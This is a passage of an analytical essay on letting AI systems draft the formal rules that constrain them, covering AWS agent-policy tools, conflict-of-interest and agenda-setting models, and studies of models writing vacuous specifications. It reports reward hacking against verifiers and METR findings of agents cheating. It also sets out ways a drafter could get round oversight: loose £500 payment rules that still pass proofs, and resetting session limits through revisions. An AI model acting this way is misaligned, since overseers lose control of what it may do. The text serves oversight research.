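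These checks are good at catching vacuous rules, but weak rules are harder to catch because they may contain no logical fault. For example, a payments rule that sets the limit at £5,000 instead of £500 could pass every check.

Cedar Analysis is more helpful when a company revises a rule, because it can compare the old version with the new one. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. The revised version limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule would have refused, even though the added condition makes the new rule look stricter. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive". An approver who sees that label before reading the drafter's explanation is likely to ask why the rule was loosened.

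A draft takes effect only if the customer adopts it, and AWS deletes unadopted drafts after seven days. In *start-policy-generation*, AWS advises customers to review drafts and try them in a log-only mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking anything. According to AWS's *CreatePolicy*, the service normally refuses a rule if its analysis finds a fault, although customers can tell it to ignore the findings. AWS enforces an accepted rule from the start unless the customer has chosen log-only mode. The command needs only a rule, a name and the set of rules to add it to, so a script could submit a draft that nobody had read unless the company's own procedures prevent it.

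AWS is sceptical of relying mainly on people to approve an agent's individual actions, partly because people get tired of approving them. Approving rules instead requires far fewer decisions, but each one matters more, because one careless approval can affect every payment the agent makes afterwards.

### Rules that depend on what the agent did earlier

In mid-2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules about sequences of actions. A Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an agent uses a tool, or cap a running total. Dogwood's logic belongs to the same family as MonPoly's. The running totals in AWS's examples include a marker for the moment of each request, presumably so that two equal payments are counted separately.

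The payments rule needs this kind of total, but changing one word can change what the rule allows. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, all three go through because the total is still zero when the requests arrive. If it adds up requests, it stops the third. An approver who imagines the agent making one payment at a time would probably see nothing wrong with either version.

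The drafting model often has to decide what a rule means where the source document is silent. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that wants to block a transfer if it would bring the 12-hour total above $50,000. The bank's document doesn't say whether failed or blocked attempts count toward that total. The model counted all requested transfers, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. AWS recommends stating the choice in the original document.

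AWS's documentation seems inconsistent about whether a refused attempt counts as a request. According to the post on drafting, refused attempts count towards a limit on requests. But AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a request event as the record of an authorised request, and lists refusals under errors. An approver can hardly be expected to resolve this inconsistency by reading the draft.

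Another of the bank's rules forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the last 15 minutes. The model translated this prohibition as a permission that lets the agent make a transfer if it has verified the caller. This works only as long as no other rule permits transfers, because one matching permission is enough in Dogwood. If the bank later adds a general permission for transfers, the agent will no longer need to verify anybody, even if nobody edits the verification rule. A rule that forbids unverified transfers would still block them.

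The drafter may also have to fill in a number. The bank wants to reject any dispute form that contains a US Social Security number. The generated rule runs a separate detector on the text and rejects the form if the confidence score for a Social Security number is at least 0.2. The bank's document gives no threshold, so the model used the default. The detector is a trained system that supplies one of the rule's concepts, as at level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

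AWS's system drafts Dogwood rules in four steps. It splits the customer's document into separate rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest, and runs the drafts through a compiler. If the compiler rejects a draft, the system tries again using the error message, up to a fixed number of times. The customer receives each formal rule next to the sentence it came from, along with a list of the rules that were set aside. The list shows the approver what the formal rules leave out, but it covers only dangers that the original document mentioned.

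The compiler checks a draft's grammar and names, but AWS warns that this can't confirm that a rule means what its author intended, and leaves that judgement to the document's owner. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on rules about past actions. The more complicated rules therefore get fewer automatic checks, even though they are also harder for people to read.

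Some rules have to stay in prose. AWS gives the example of telling an agent to always act in the customer's best financial interest, which sets no condition on any particular action. AWS says such a requirement belongs in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training. The gateway can't enforce it, so whether the agent complies depends on how its model interprets the words.

### Would Dogwood enforce the £500 rule?

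Dogwood looks well suited to the payments rule at first. AWS's *Temporal policies* allows windows of up to 24 hours, the period the company chose. Dogwood can't look back 30 days to check when the company added a payee, but the payment tool could supply that date with each request.

Dogwood remembers only one session, a series of requests that share an identifying code. The agent's software supplies the code, and a new session starts with an empty history. If the agent pays a new supplier £500 in one session and the software then opens another, the agent can pay the same supplier £500 again. AWS warns customers not to rely on session limits against a determined caller. Its post on drafting lists rules that no rewording can make enforceable, including a cap across all of a customer's sessions.

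The company's rule covers the supplier over the last 24 hours, across all the agent's sessions, so AWS's drafting system ought to leave it untranslated. A less careful drafter might translate it anyway, producing a formula that looks almost the same as the correct one, compiles and works in a short trial, but restarts the limit with every session.

Even revising the rules can reset the limit. When a company adds or changes a rule about past actions, AWS ends the current sessions because their histories no longer match the rules in force. If the agent had used its full £500 by noon and the company then approved an unrelated change, the next session would begin with a total of zero. An agent that could propose revisions would therefore have a way to reset its own limit, even if every revision were harmless.

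### Automatic policy refinement

Another AWS product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests a model's answers against a company's policy instead of controlling an agent's tools. For example, it could check whether a staff chatbot was right to tell an employee that she qualifies for parental leave. Language models translate the chatbot's answer into formal statements, and a logic program compares those with the policy.

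In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026), AWS announced that the product could also propose repairs to the policy. AWS runs the refinement engine that drafts these revisions, which change the standard the product uses to judge a model's answers.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* uses an example policy with four saved tests. In one test, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months' service that he qualifies for parental leave. The customer expects the product to reject the answer, but the formal policy accepts it because its only relevant rule grants leave after six months without excluding part-time staff. The customer starts a repair by supplying the original policy document and, optionally, an instruction in English.

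The engine proposes a change, runs the saved tests and adjusts the change if a test still fails. The customer then sees which rules and definitions would change, and the result of each test before and after. AWS says the engine has "suggestion authority" and the customer has "commit authority". But on the review screen, the customer accepts or discards the proposed changes as a set, so accepting a useful repair could mean accepting an unwanted one too.

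AWS tells customers that they can accept a proposal with confidence if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. Four tests seem too few for that confidence. Excluding everyone with less than nine months' service might fix the same failure as excluding part-time staff. To tell the two repairs apart, the customer needs a test that gives different results under each, such as one on a full-time employee with eight months' service. Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness in drafts that accepted every valid case but also some invalid ones. The engine also uses the saved tests to choose its proposal, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing tests it hasn't used.

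Customers can also request a report that scores the formal policy from 0 to 1 on how much of the original document it covers and how accurately, and links each rule to the sentences that support it. This report is probably a better guide than the test results alone, because it could reveal a repair that passes the tests by departing from the document.

The formal rules can be hard to judge even when they are short. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests a repair for a policy that grants leave to all full-time staff:

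$$\mathrm{full\text{-}time}\;\wedge\;\mathrm{months}>12\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{eligible}$$

The formula doesn't cover people with less service, though most readers would assume they are not eligible. If a chatbot tells a full-time employee with eight months' service that she qualifies, this rule neither proves nor disproves the answer. Rejecting it requires a second rule that denies leave to people with 12 months' service or less, which the same guide gives as a possible fix.

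The engine can also rewrite the definitions of terms. If a policy contains two names for length of service, the engine might merge them and add that two years means 24 months. Such repairs require neither tests nor the original document. They are usually harmless, but a new definition can change what a rule does without changing the rule's wording. In the payments case, a new definition of "payee" could alter the limit for some suppliers while the £500 figure in the formula stayed the same.

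AWS also recommends a chat assistant, Kiro CLI, that can explain why a test failed, suggest a repair and apply it when told to. This could save a non-specialist a lot of time, but the person approving a change may then get both the change and the reasons for it from AI.

RoboGuard is the only one of these systems whose published description shows the same model drafting the rules and planning the actions.

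| System | Drafter | Bound system | Relation | Approver | Checks before a rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | GPT-4o, shielded from users | Robot planner running on GPT-4o | Same model with separate instructions | The designer approves the English rules; nobody approves the formulas | None on whether the formulas match the rules |
| AgentCore Policy with Cedar | Language model that AWS doesn't name | Any agent that reaches its tools through the gateway | Not known | The customer | Tool names and inputs, logical faults and conflicts; log-only trial optional |
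| AgentCore Policy with Dogwood | AWS drafting system, model not named | Any agent that reaches its tools through the gateway | Not known | The customer, ideally the owner of the original document | Grammar and names; log-only trial optional |
| Automatic policy refinement | AWS refinement engine | Model whose answers the product checks | Not known | The customer, who accepts or discards the changes as a set | Saved tests for rule repairs; report on faithfulness to the document optional |

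## In what sense does an AI system have an interest in its own specification?

In professional ethics, a conflict of interest is a feature of a situation, and saying that someone has one is not an accusation. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 Institute of Medicine report, defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The chapter builds on earlier work, including the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993).

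A doctor who owns shares in a drug company and runs a trial of its new drug has a conflict of interest, even if she runs the trial perfectly. Her primary interests are her patients' welfare and sound research, and her secondary interest is the value of her shares. Owning shares isn't wrong in itself, and the National Academies regard most secondary interests as legitimate as long as they don't outweigh the primary ones.

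According to the National Academies, outsiders usually can't establish a doctor's motives reliably, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging only her decisions is also difficult. Many of the people affected can't do it, and experts may find a mistake only after it has done harm. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons for several choices. An approver who reads a drafted payments rule has much the same problem. She can't see why the drafter chose to count bank accounts instead of suppliers, and either choice is defensible.

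### Does the term fit a system that may have no wants?

The National Academies were writing about people and did not extend their definition to AI. Part of it applies easily to AI systems, because it requires no finding about motives, and the National Academies note that a secondary interest can influence people who aren't conscious of it. But the definition does require a secondary interest, and an AI system may not want anything.

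A less demanding definition of a stake avoids this difficulty. A drafter has a stake if something other than the company's intention makes it more likely to choose wording that gives the constrained system more freedom or makes its tests easier to pass. A calculator has no stake in its owner's tax bill, because nothing about how it works favours a low figure. A language model may have a stake in its specification because of its training, its dispositions or the business of the company that made it.

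Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies assess severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do, asking three questions about each. The right-hand column below applies these questions to the payments agent.

| Question | For the drafter of the payments rule |
|---|---|
| How valuable is the secondary interest? | How much easier a loose rule makes the agent's work, or how much reward loose rules earned in training |
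| How close is the relationship? | Whether the drafter is the agent's own model, a related model or an unrelated one |
| How much discretion is there? | Most when the drafter proposes rules, least when it translates them |
| How valuable is the primary interest? | What the company could lose to a fake supplier |
| How far do the consequences reach? | One rule governs every payment the agent makes |
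| How much accountability is there? | Whether somebody independent reviews the draft |

On the last point, the National Academies add that reviewers must have no conflicts of their own, which is a problem if the reviewer is another copy of the drafter. The Academies do allow some conflicts to continue. For example, a hospital may let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial if the trial needs her expertise and safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

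### Training that rewards passing the verifier

Language models learn formal work partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier can supply these scores with little human effort, whereas two computer scientists can need about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 simple programs, according to an estimate cited in *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025). The training method in *Re:Form* uses the verifier's feedback and no human judgements.

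This works less well when the model writes the specification too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, explain the problem with two sets. Let ⟦P⟧ be all the pairs of inputs and outputs that a program can produce, and ⟦S⟧ all the pairs that a specification accepts. The verifier for Dafny, the programming language they use, checks only one direction:

$$⟦P⟧ \subseteq ⟦S⟧$$

The specification must accept everything the program does. It may also accept any other behaviour, so the vacuous postcondition "true" always passes.

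The training method that Huang and colleagues use compares each attempt with others at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model drafts four specifications for the same program, and the only reward is 1 point for passing the verifier. Three drafts are ambitious but the verifier can't prove them, and the fourth is vacuous and passes. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives the vacuous draft an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The model becomes more likely to write vacuous specifications, although the calculation doesn't involve any desires the model might have.

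Huang and colleagues reduce this pull by also testing each verified draft on outputs that the program can't produce. One of their programs finds the largest number in a list, so a good specification should reject the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. In their example, a weak draft rejects one of four wrong answers and scores 0.25, while a better one rejects three and scores 0.75. This is a clear improvement, but the score still compares the specification with the program, not with what people intended. If the payments agent's code already sends £5,000 to new suppliers, a specification that matched the code exactly would get full marks.

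The problem also arises outside specifications. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers. Suppose that at first, out of 100 answers, 50 are right and accepted, 10 are wrong but accepted, and 40 are wrong and rejected. After training, 45 might be right and accepted, and another 45 wrong but accepted. The average reward would have risen from 60 to 90 per cent, while the share of right answers fell from 50 to 45 per cent. In the paper's experiments, a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

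*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* found a similar effect with formal specifications. When a postcondition was trivial, the model could earn its reward with a program that always returned the same value. The model hadn't written those postconditions, so this is evidence that models can learn to exploit weak specifications in training, but not that training makes models write them. However, a model that drafts its own specification could create the weakness as well as exploit it.

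*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training environment in which an audit rejects any attempt that alters the specification, even if the verifier would accept it. This prevents a model from earning reward by weakening the specification. With the specification fixed, the share of programs that passed verification on one benchmark rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. A drafter can't have the same safeguard, because its job is to write or change the specification.

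### Dispositions of the model

Training can also leave a model with general tendencies that could affect how it drafts its own limits. A model that tends to resist being changed might write rules that are hard to tighten later, and one that tends to game its evaluators might write a specification that is easy to get around.

There is recent evidence of gaming. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in a test or using strategies forbidden by the task, and it believes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging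 Face during a test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the automated scorer worked.

Neither report shows a model slanting its own specification. The models were trying to pass tests that other people had set, and a model drafting a payments rule may face no such test. The reports are still relevant because a specification combined with a verifier is an automated scorer. The evidence makes a self-serving draft more plausible but doesn't show how often one would occur.

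Doctors and researchers often have to disclose their secondary interests, and a company might similarly ask the model about its dispositions. But the answer may be incomplete. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to avoid certain ingredients in dishes. Its compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for listing its own constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its answers still predicted its behaviour better than a probe of its internal activity did, but a drafting model could follow a tendency that it doesn't mention when asked.

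### The developer's business

The company that develops the drafter has interests in the ordinary sense. If it also sells a payments agent, it may prefer permissive rules for that agent, because one that rarely stops for approval is more convenient and probably easier to sell. The company could pass this preference on to the drafter through its choice of training examples, without ever instructing the model to favour its products. But it also has a reason to prefer strict rules, because a large fraud would damage its reputation. This argument is based on commercial incentives, not on a known case of a developer loosening a specification.

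A developer's influence over documents about its own products is easier to observe. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June post before publication. METR says it understood this review to be about confidentiality and that the review didn't change its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the evaluation is therefore not robust formal oversight. METR's August report discloses that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators, and that these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings. By the National Academies' definition, both organisations had conflicts of interest, whether or not those conflicts distorted anything.

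### Why a veto does not settle the matter

The right to reject a draft may give people little protection from a drafter who has a stake in it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) show why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which studies local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and the voters either accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass, perhaps because she sincerely believes in the value of schools. Voters can't choose a smaller increase, because nobody else is allowed to propose one.

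Romer and Rosenthal's model is not about AI, and they do not draw the analogy to specifications used here. Suppose that, on a scale of permissiveness from 0 to 100, the rule in force is at 10 and stops nearly every payment to a new payee. The approver's ideal is 40, which might be the £500 rule, and the drafter's ideal is 100, which means no limit. Suppose also that the approver dislikes a rule in proportion to its distance from 40, in either direction, and accepts a draft she likes exactly as much as the rule in force.

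The current rule is 30 points away from her ideal, so she accepts anything between 10 and 70. If her ideal is a and the rule in force is q, the most permissive draft she will accept is:

$$x^{*}=2a-q=2\times 40-10=70$$

The drafter proposes 70, which might mean a limit of £5,000, and she accepts. She is as far from her ideal as before, and the drafter gets all the benefit of the change.

The result depends heavily on the rule in force. If that rule were at 30, the approver would accept nothing above 50. Romer and Rosenthal find the same pattern in budgets, where a worse fallback gives the official more power. Most voters may even be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval, because she can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. Similarly, if a company starts its agent on an extremely strict rule, its staff will accept almost any relief the drafter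 offers, even though the strict rule may feel safe.

The approver's attitude to risk matters too. If she considers each point of excess permissiveness twice as bad as a point of excess strictness, the highest draft she accepts is 55. The drafter still gets a more permissive specification than the approver would have chosen, though a much less permissive one than before.

Letting the approver amend the draft or giving her a rival draft helps more. If she can amend the draft, she can change 70 to 40, her ideal. She will prefer a rival draft at 45 to one at 70, because it is 5 points from her ideal instead of 30. A drafter that expected this rival would have to offer something between 35 and 45 to have a chance. Competition can therefore improve the original draft even if nobody adopts the rival, provided that the rival isn't biased in the same direction.

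A good objection to using this model for AI is that a company can get a new draft from an AI system within seconds, while voters may have to wait a year for another proposal. An approver who keeps refusing might work her way down from 70 to 40. However, she has to know that something better is possible, and each new draft takes time to read. Some products also present changes much as a referendum does. For example, AWS's policy refinement asks customers to accept or discard a set of proposed changes as a whole.

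The drafter doesn't have to calculate any of this. If training rewarded both getting drafts approved and easily meeting the approved specification, it would probably favour drafts near the edge of what approvers accept, which are the ones a deliberate agenda setter would choose.

### Formal and real authority

The example with the scale also assumes that the approver can tell where a draft lies on it. Her veto protects her only against loosening that she notices. If she mistakes a draft at 90 for one at 60, she will approve it and end up worse off than under the old rule.

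*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal, such as a chief executive, can always overrule a subordinate, but she has to spend time and effort to learn which project suits her best. If she doesn't learn this, she usually does best to approve the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

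Suppose the principal is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Her best project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is:

$$u_P=E\,B+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B-g_P(E)$$

The first term covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself, the second covers cases where she approves the subordinate's proposal, and g_P(E) is the cost of becoming informed. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

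Aghion and Tirole were writing about organisations of people, and the figures here only illustrate how their model might apply to specifications. Suppose an approver studies one draft in five closely enough to judge it, the drafter always has a proposal, and α is 0.6. The drafter then has real authority over 80 per cent of the rules, and the approver gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 per cent of the possible value, before subtracting the effort of studying the drafts. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as factors that give subordinates more real authority. An approver with fifty drafted rules and a deadline would face both, even without any psychological influence on her.

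In their model, giving up control also has a benefit, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect their superiors to overrule them less often. This benefit is probably smaller with an AI drafter, since rejecting one draft doesn't obviously reduce the effort the AI puts into the next. If so, close review takes the approver's time but does little to reduce the drafter's initiative, and a company has less reason to limit it than it would with human staff.

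### The case against calling it an interest

Sceptics can accept all these models and still deny that they describe AI drafters. Unlike an agenda setter, a language model may not want anything and may simply make mistakes. Calling those mistakes self-interested would then suggest a pattern that isn't there, and might lead a company to guard against favouritism when it needs a more accurate drafter.

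*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to make this disagreement precise. It divides a model's errors into two parts:

$$\mathrm{error}=\mathrm{bias}^2+\mathrm{variance}$$

Bias is a consistent lean towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. The paper compares failures caused mainly by bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and those caused mainly by variance to industrial accidents. In one artificial setting, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger.

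Suppose two drafters each write the £500 limit four times. The first produces limits of £300, £400, £600 and £700. They average £500, so there is no bias, and the variance is 25,000. The second produces £600, £650, £650 and £700. These average £650, so the squared bias is 22,500 and the variance is 1,250. The total errors are similar, at 25,000 and 23,750, but the remedies differ. Comparing several drafts would expose the first drafter's mistakes but might miss the second's, because those limits are all too high and agree fairly well with one another.

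A tendency to write loose rules wouldn't by itself prove that the drafter favours itself, because training that rewards passing the verifier could produce the same tendency. Asking the same drafter to write the same rule for an unrelated system from another developer helps separate the two explanations. If the drafter favours itself, the rule for the other system should be stricter, but if the tendency comes from training, both rules should be about equally loose.

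| Explanation | Errors when the drafter writes its own rule | Errors when it writes the rule for the unrelated system |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes with no stake behind them | Too strict about as often as too loose | The same |
| Training that rewarded passing the verifier | Mostly too loose | Still mostly too loose |
| A disposition to favour itself | Mostly too loose | Less lean, or none |
| The developer's wish to sell permissive products | Mostly too loose | Less lean, or none |

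The last two rows differ if the other system comes from the same developer but is otherwise unrelated to the drafter. A commercial lean should remain, while a lean towards the drafter should shrink.

Such a comparison needs the original drafts, because later checks tend to remove more strict errors than loose ones. Strict rules are harder to prove, so the verifier rejects more of them. Staff also notice when a strict rule blocks a genuine invoice, but may not notice when a loose one lets a fraudulent payment through. Suppose a drafter makes five strict errors and five loose ones, and these checks remove four of the strict errors but only one of the loose ones. Four of the five remaining errors then favour the agent, even though the drafter had no stake.

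## Can a specification favour its author and still pass the verifier?

A specification can favour its author and still pass, because the verifier only checks the agent's behaviour against the formula it receives. If that formula is looser than the company's rule, an agent can break the rule and still have a valid proof. Experiments show that language models often write specifications that are too loose, but it is much less clear that they do so in their own favour.

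### Four loose versions of the payments rule

The faithful formula caps the total unapproved payments to each new payee at £500 over any 24 hours. Each draft below also contains a £500 limit and looks much like the original.

| What the draft limits to £500 | What a fake supplier can receive | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each unapproved payment to a new payee | Ten payments of £499 in a few minutes, or £4,990 | Quantity: it limits a payment instead of a total |
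| The total to a new payee in each calendar day | £500 at 11.59 p.m. and £500 at 12.01 a.m., or £1,000 in two minutes | Time: the total restarts at midnight |
| The total to a new bank account in any 24 hours | £500 in each of five accounts, or £2,500 | Identity: it counts accounts instead of their owners |
| The total to a new payee in any 24 hours through the "transfer" tool | Any amount through the refund tool | Scope: it leaves out one way of paying |

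On paper, the last draft differs from the faithful formula by one subscript:

$$\forall p\;\forall t:\quad \mathrm{new}(p,t)\;\Rightarrow\;\sum_{i\,\in\,U_{\mathrm{transfer}}(p,t)}\mathrm{amount}(i)\;\le\;500$$

All four drafts have valid proofs. For the first, the agent's software only has to compare each payment with £500 before sending it. For the other three, suppose the software keeps a running total c and refuses any payment that would take c above 500. The total starts at zero. After that, a refused payment leaves c unchanged, an accepted one raises it to 500 at most, and the passing of time can only lower it. So c never exceeds 500, whether it is today's total, the total for one account or the total of transfers alone.

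The quantity, time and scope drafts are also hard to detect in use. Except on the 25-hour day in autumn when the clocks go back, they never block a payment that the company's rule would allow, so neither staff complaints nor a trial with genuine invoices would expose them.

The identity draft is looser for an owner with five new accounts but stricter when an established supplier changes its bank details, because the replacement account counts as new. A drafter could truthfully recommend it as protection against fraudsters who change bank details, and an approver might accept it for that reason without noticing that it is looser for owners with several new accounts.

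### False assumptions

A draft can also state the rule correctly but get the world model wrong. Suppose the specification counts owners, as the company intended, but the world model assumes that every owner has exactly one account. The agent's software keeps a total for each account. In the model, each account's total is also its owner's total, so the verifier proves that the software meets the specification. In reality, the owner of five accounts still receives £2,500. An approver who read only the specification would miss the error.

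A false assumption can make the rule vacuous. If the world model assumes that a person approves every payment to a new payee, the sum of unapproved payments is always zero and every agent passes. False assumptions, like other errors in the world model, can at least come to light in the company's own records. A payee list that shows two accounts for one supplier would disprove the first assumption.

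In program specifications, many assumptions are in the precondition. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 189 tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the new list is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and those after it have moved one place to the left. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k is 2, counting from 0, the answer is 1, 2, 4, 5.

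If a drafter wrote "True" as the precondition, the program could assume nothing about its input. It would then have to handle k = 5, where there is no element to remove and no output can satisfy all three parts. Even a good program would fail, so this careless precondition would make the author's work harder. The opposite extreme, "False", would help the author, because no input satisfies it and so any program passes. Few approvers would accept "False" if they saw it, but a less obvious precondition can do similar damage. For example, requiring k to be 0 would let the verifier certify a program that can only delete the first element.

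Ye and colleagues' tests for this task include three wrong outputs, each of which breaks exactly one part of the postcondition. The output [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before position k, and [1, 2, 4, 4] changes one after it. If a draft omitted the part covering elements after k, a program that returned [1, 2, 4, 4] could pass. The correct program would pass too, so a successful proof wouldn't reveal the omission. For 52.3 per cent of the tasks, OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model in the 2025 tests, wrote a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict.

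### Requirements that go missing

In the experiment closest to self-drafting, each model has to meet a specification it wrote itself. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, set 400 programming tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives a requirement in ordinary language and the name, inputs and output type of the function it has to write. It first writes a specification, then a program to satisfy it. If the verifier rejects the program, the model may revise the program and the hints that guide the proof, but not the specification.

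People had also written a reference specification for each task, broken down into separate obligations, and the model never sees it in this part of the experiment. Qian and colleagues use it in two of their three measures:

- Validity means that the verifier accepts the program against the specification the model was given.
- Coverage is the share of the reference obligations that the model's specification includes. A logic program decides this by checking whether the model's clauses imply each obligation. For preconditions the implication runs the other way, so a draft gets no credit for assuming more than the reference does.
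- Joint success requires a valid program and full coverage on the same task.

In one of the Python tasks, the function should return x if a flag is true and y if it is false. Claude Sonnet 5's first specification stated only that the result is x when the flag is true. Its coverage was one half, and a program that returned 0 instead of y would have satisfied it.

Qian and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and DeepSeek V3.2. When the models had one attempt at each task, 71 per cent of the programs passed the verifier, but only about 44 per cent both passed and had a complete specification. More than a third of the programs that passed therefore had an incomplete specification. The real share may be somewhat lower, because the scoring gives no credit for clauses that the logic program can't interpret.

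Kimi-K2.7-Code's results in Rust show most clearly the risk of relying on the verifier alone. Qian and colleagues ran the 100 tasks once with the model's own specifications and once with the reference ones.

| Specification | Valid programs | Average coverage | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 91 | 69.7% | 57 |
| Reference | 91 | 100% | 91 |

The model's specifications seem as good as the reference ones when judged by validity alone. The 34-point gap in joint success comes entirely from programs that the verifier accepted against incomplete specifications.

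The two totals of 91 also cover slightly different tasks. With the reference specifications, the model passed four tasks it had previously failed and failed four it had previously passed. Two of the new failures involved multiplication. The reference specification required the program to rule out results too large for the computer's number format, and the model couldn't show that its programs did so. Its own specifications had left this requirement out, so its programs had passed. In these two cases the model's specifications were easier for it to meet than the reference, although we can't tell why from the result.

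A more complete specification tends to be harder to satisfy. Qian and colleagues also tried having the model list every requirement before writing any formal text. Average coverage rose from about 72 to 78 per cent, but validity fell from 71 to about 66 per cent. For Kimi-K2.7-Code in Rust, the number of valid programs dropped from 91 to 60. Some of this fall may be due to needlessly complicated or overly strict clauses, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, but some of it is probably due to the specifications requiring more of the programs.

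When the models were allowed to repair rejected programs, DeepSeek V3.2's valid C programs rose from 34 to 60, but its joint successes rose only from 8 to 11. A company that tracked the number of proofs would have seen a large improvement, though most of it would have had little value.

### What training on proofs does to a specification

Training can also push a model towards specifications that are easy to prove. Yan and colleagues observed this when they trained models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. In one version, they rewarded the model for correct grammar and for passing the verifier. Its pass rate rose considerably, but the quality of its specifications kept falling because it had learned to leave out clauses the verifier couldn't prove and to write trivial ones the verifier could.

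Yan and colleagues measured quality with what they call a subset check, which compares a draft with a reference specification. It consists of two implications:

$$\mathrm{pre}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Rightarrow\mathrm{pre}_{\mathrm{draft}}$$

$$\mathrm{pre}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Rightarrow\big(\mathrm{post}_{\mathrm{draft}}\Rightarrow\mathrm{post}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first test requires the draft to cover every input that the reference covers, so a precondition of "False" fails because it covers no inputs. The second test requires the draft to guarantee at least as much as the reference for those inputs. For the payments rule, the draft that limits individual payments fails the second test, because ten payments of £499 satisfy the draft but break the reference. A draft that limited the total to £400 would pass, because any agent that stays under £400 also stays under £500.

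When Yan and colleagues added a reward for passing this check, quality stopped declining and the pass rate fell slightly. Since the training was otherwise similar, this is strong evidence that the original reward caused the weakness. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in frontier models, which are far bigger and are also rewarded for many other things in training.

The subset check is also limited by its reference specifications, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without a person reviewing each one. If Claude missed an obligation, a draft that missed it too could still earn full reward. Yan and colleagues point out that a trained model can improve on its reference, and some of their models did, but the check does not specifically reward this.

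### Specifications that copy a fault

A detailed specification can still be wrong if the drafter takes its details from a faulty program, which could easily happen when the agent is already running. Suppose the payments agent's software resets its total at midnight, and the company asks a model to write a specification from both the rule and the software. If the model writes a limit per calendar day, the proof will succeed and the company will have adopted the agent's mistake as its rule.

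Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how often models do something like this. They collected 500 programming contest problems, with 500 correct and 903 faulty programs that people had written to solve them. Each model saw the requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in a formal language for C. The verifier checked the program against that specification, and a faulty program should fail this check if the specification is faithful to the requirement.

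When a faulty program passed the verifier, Wang and colleagues classified the specification as either weak or misled. A misled specification follows the faulty program instead of the requirement. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. A weak specification might require only that the result be one of the two numbers, while a misled one would require it to be the first. Given 3 and 7, the weak specification accepts both 3 and the correct answer, 7. The misled specification accepts only 3, so it would reject a correct program.

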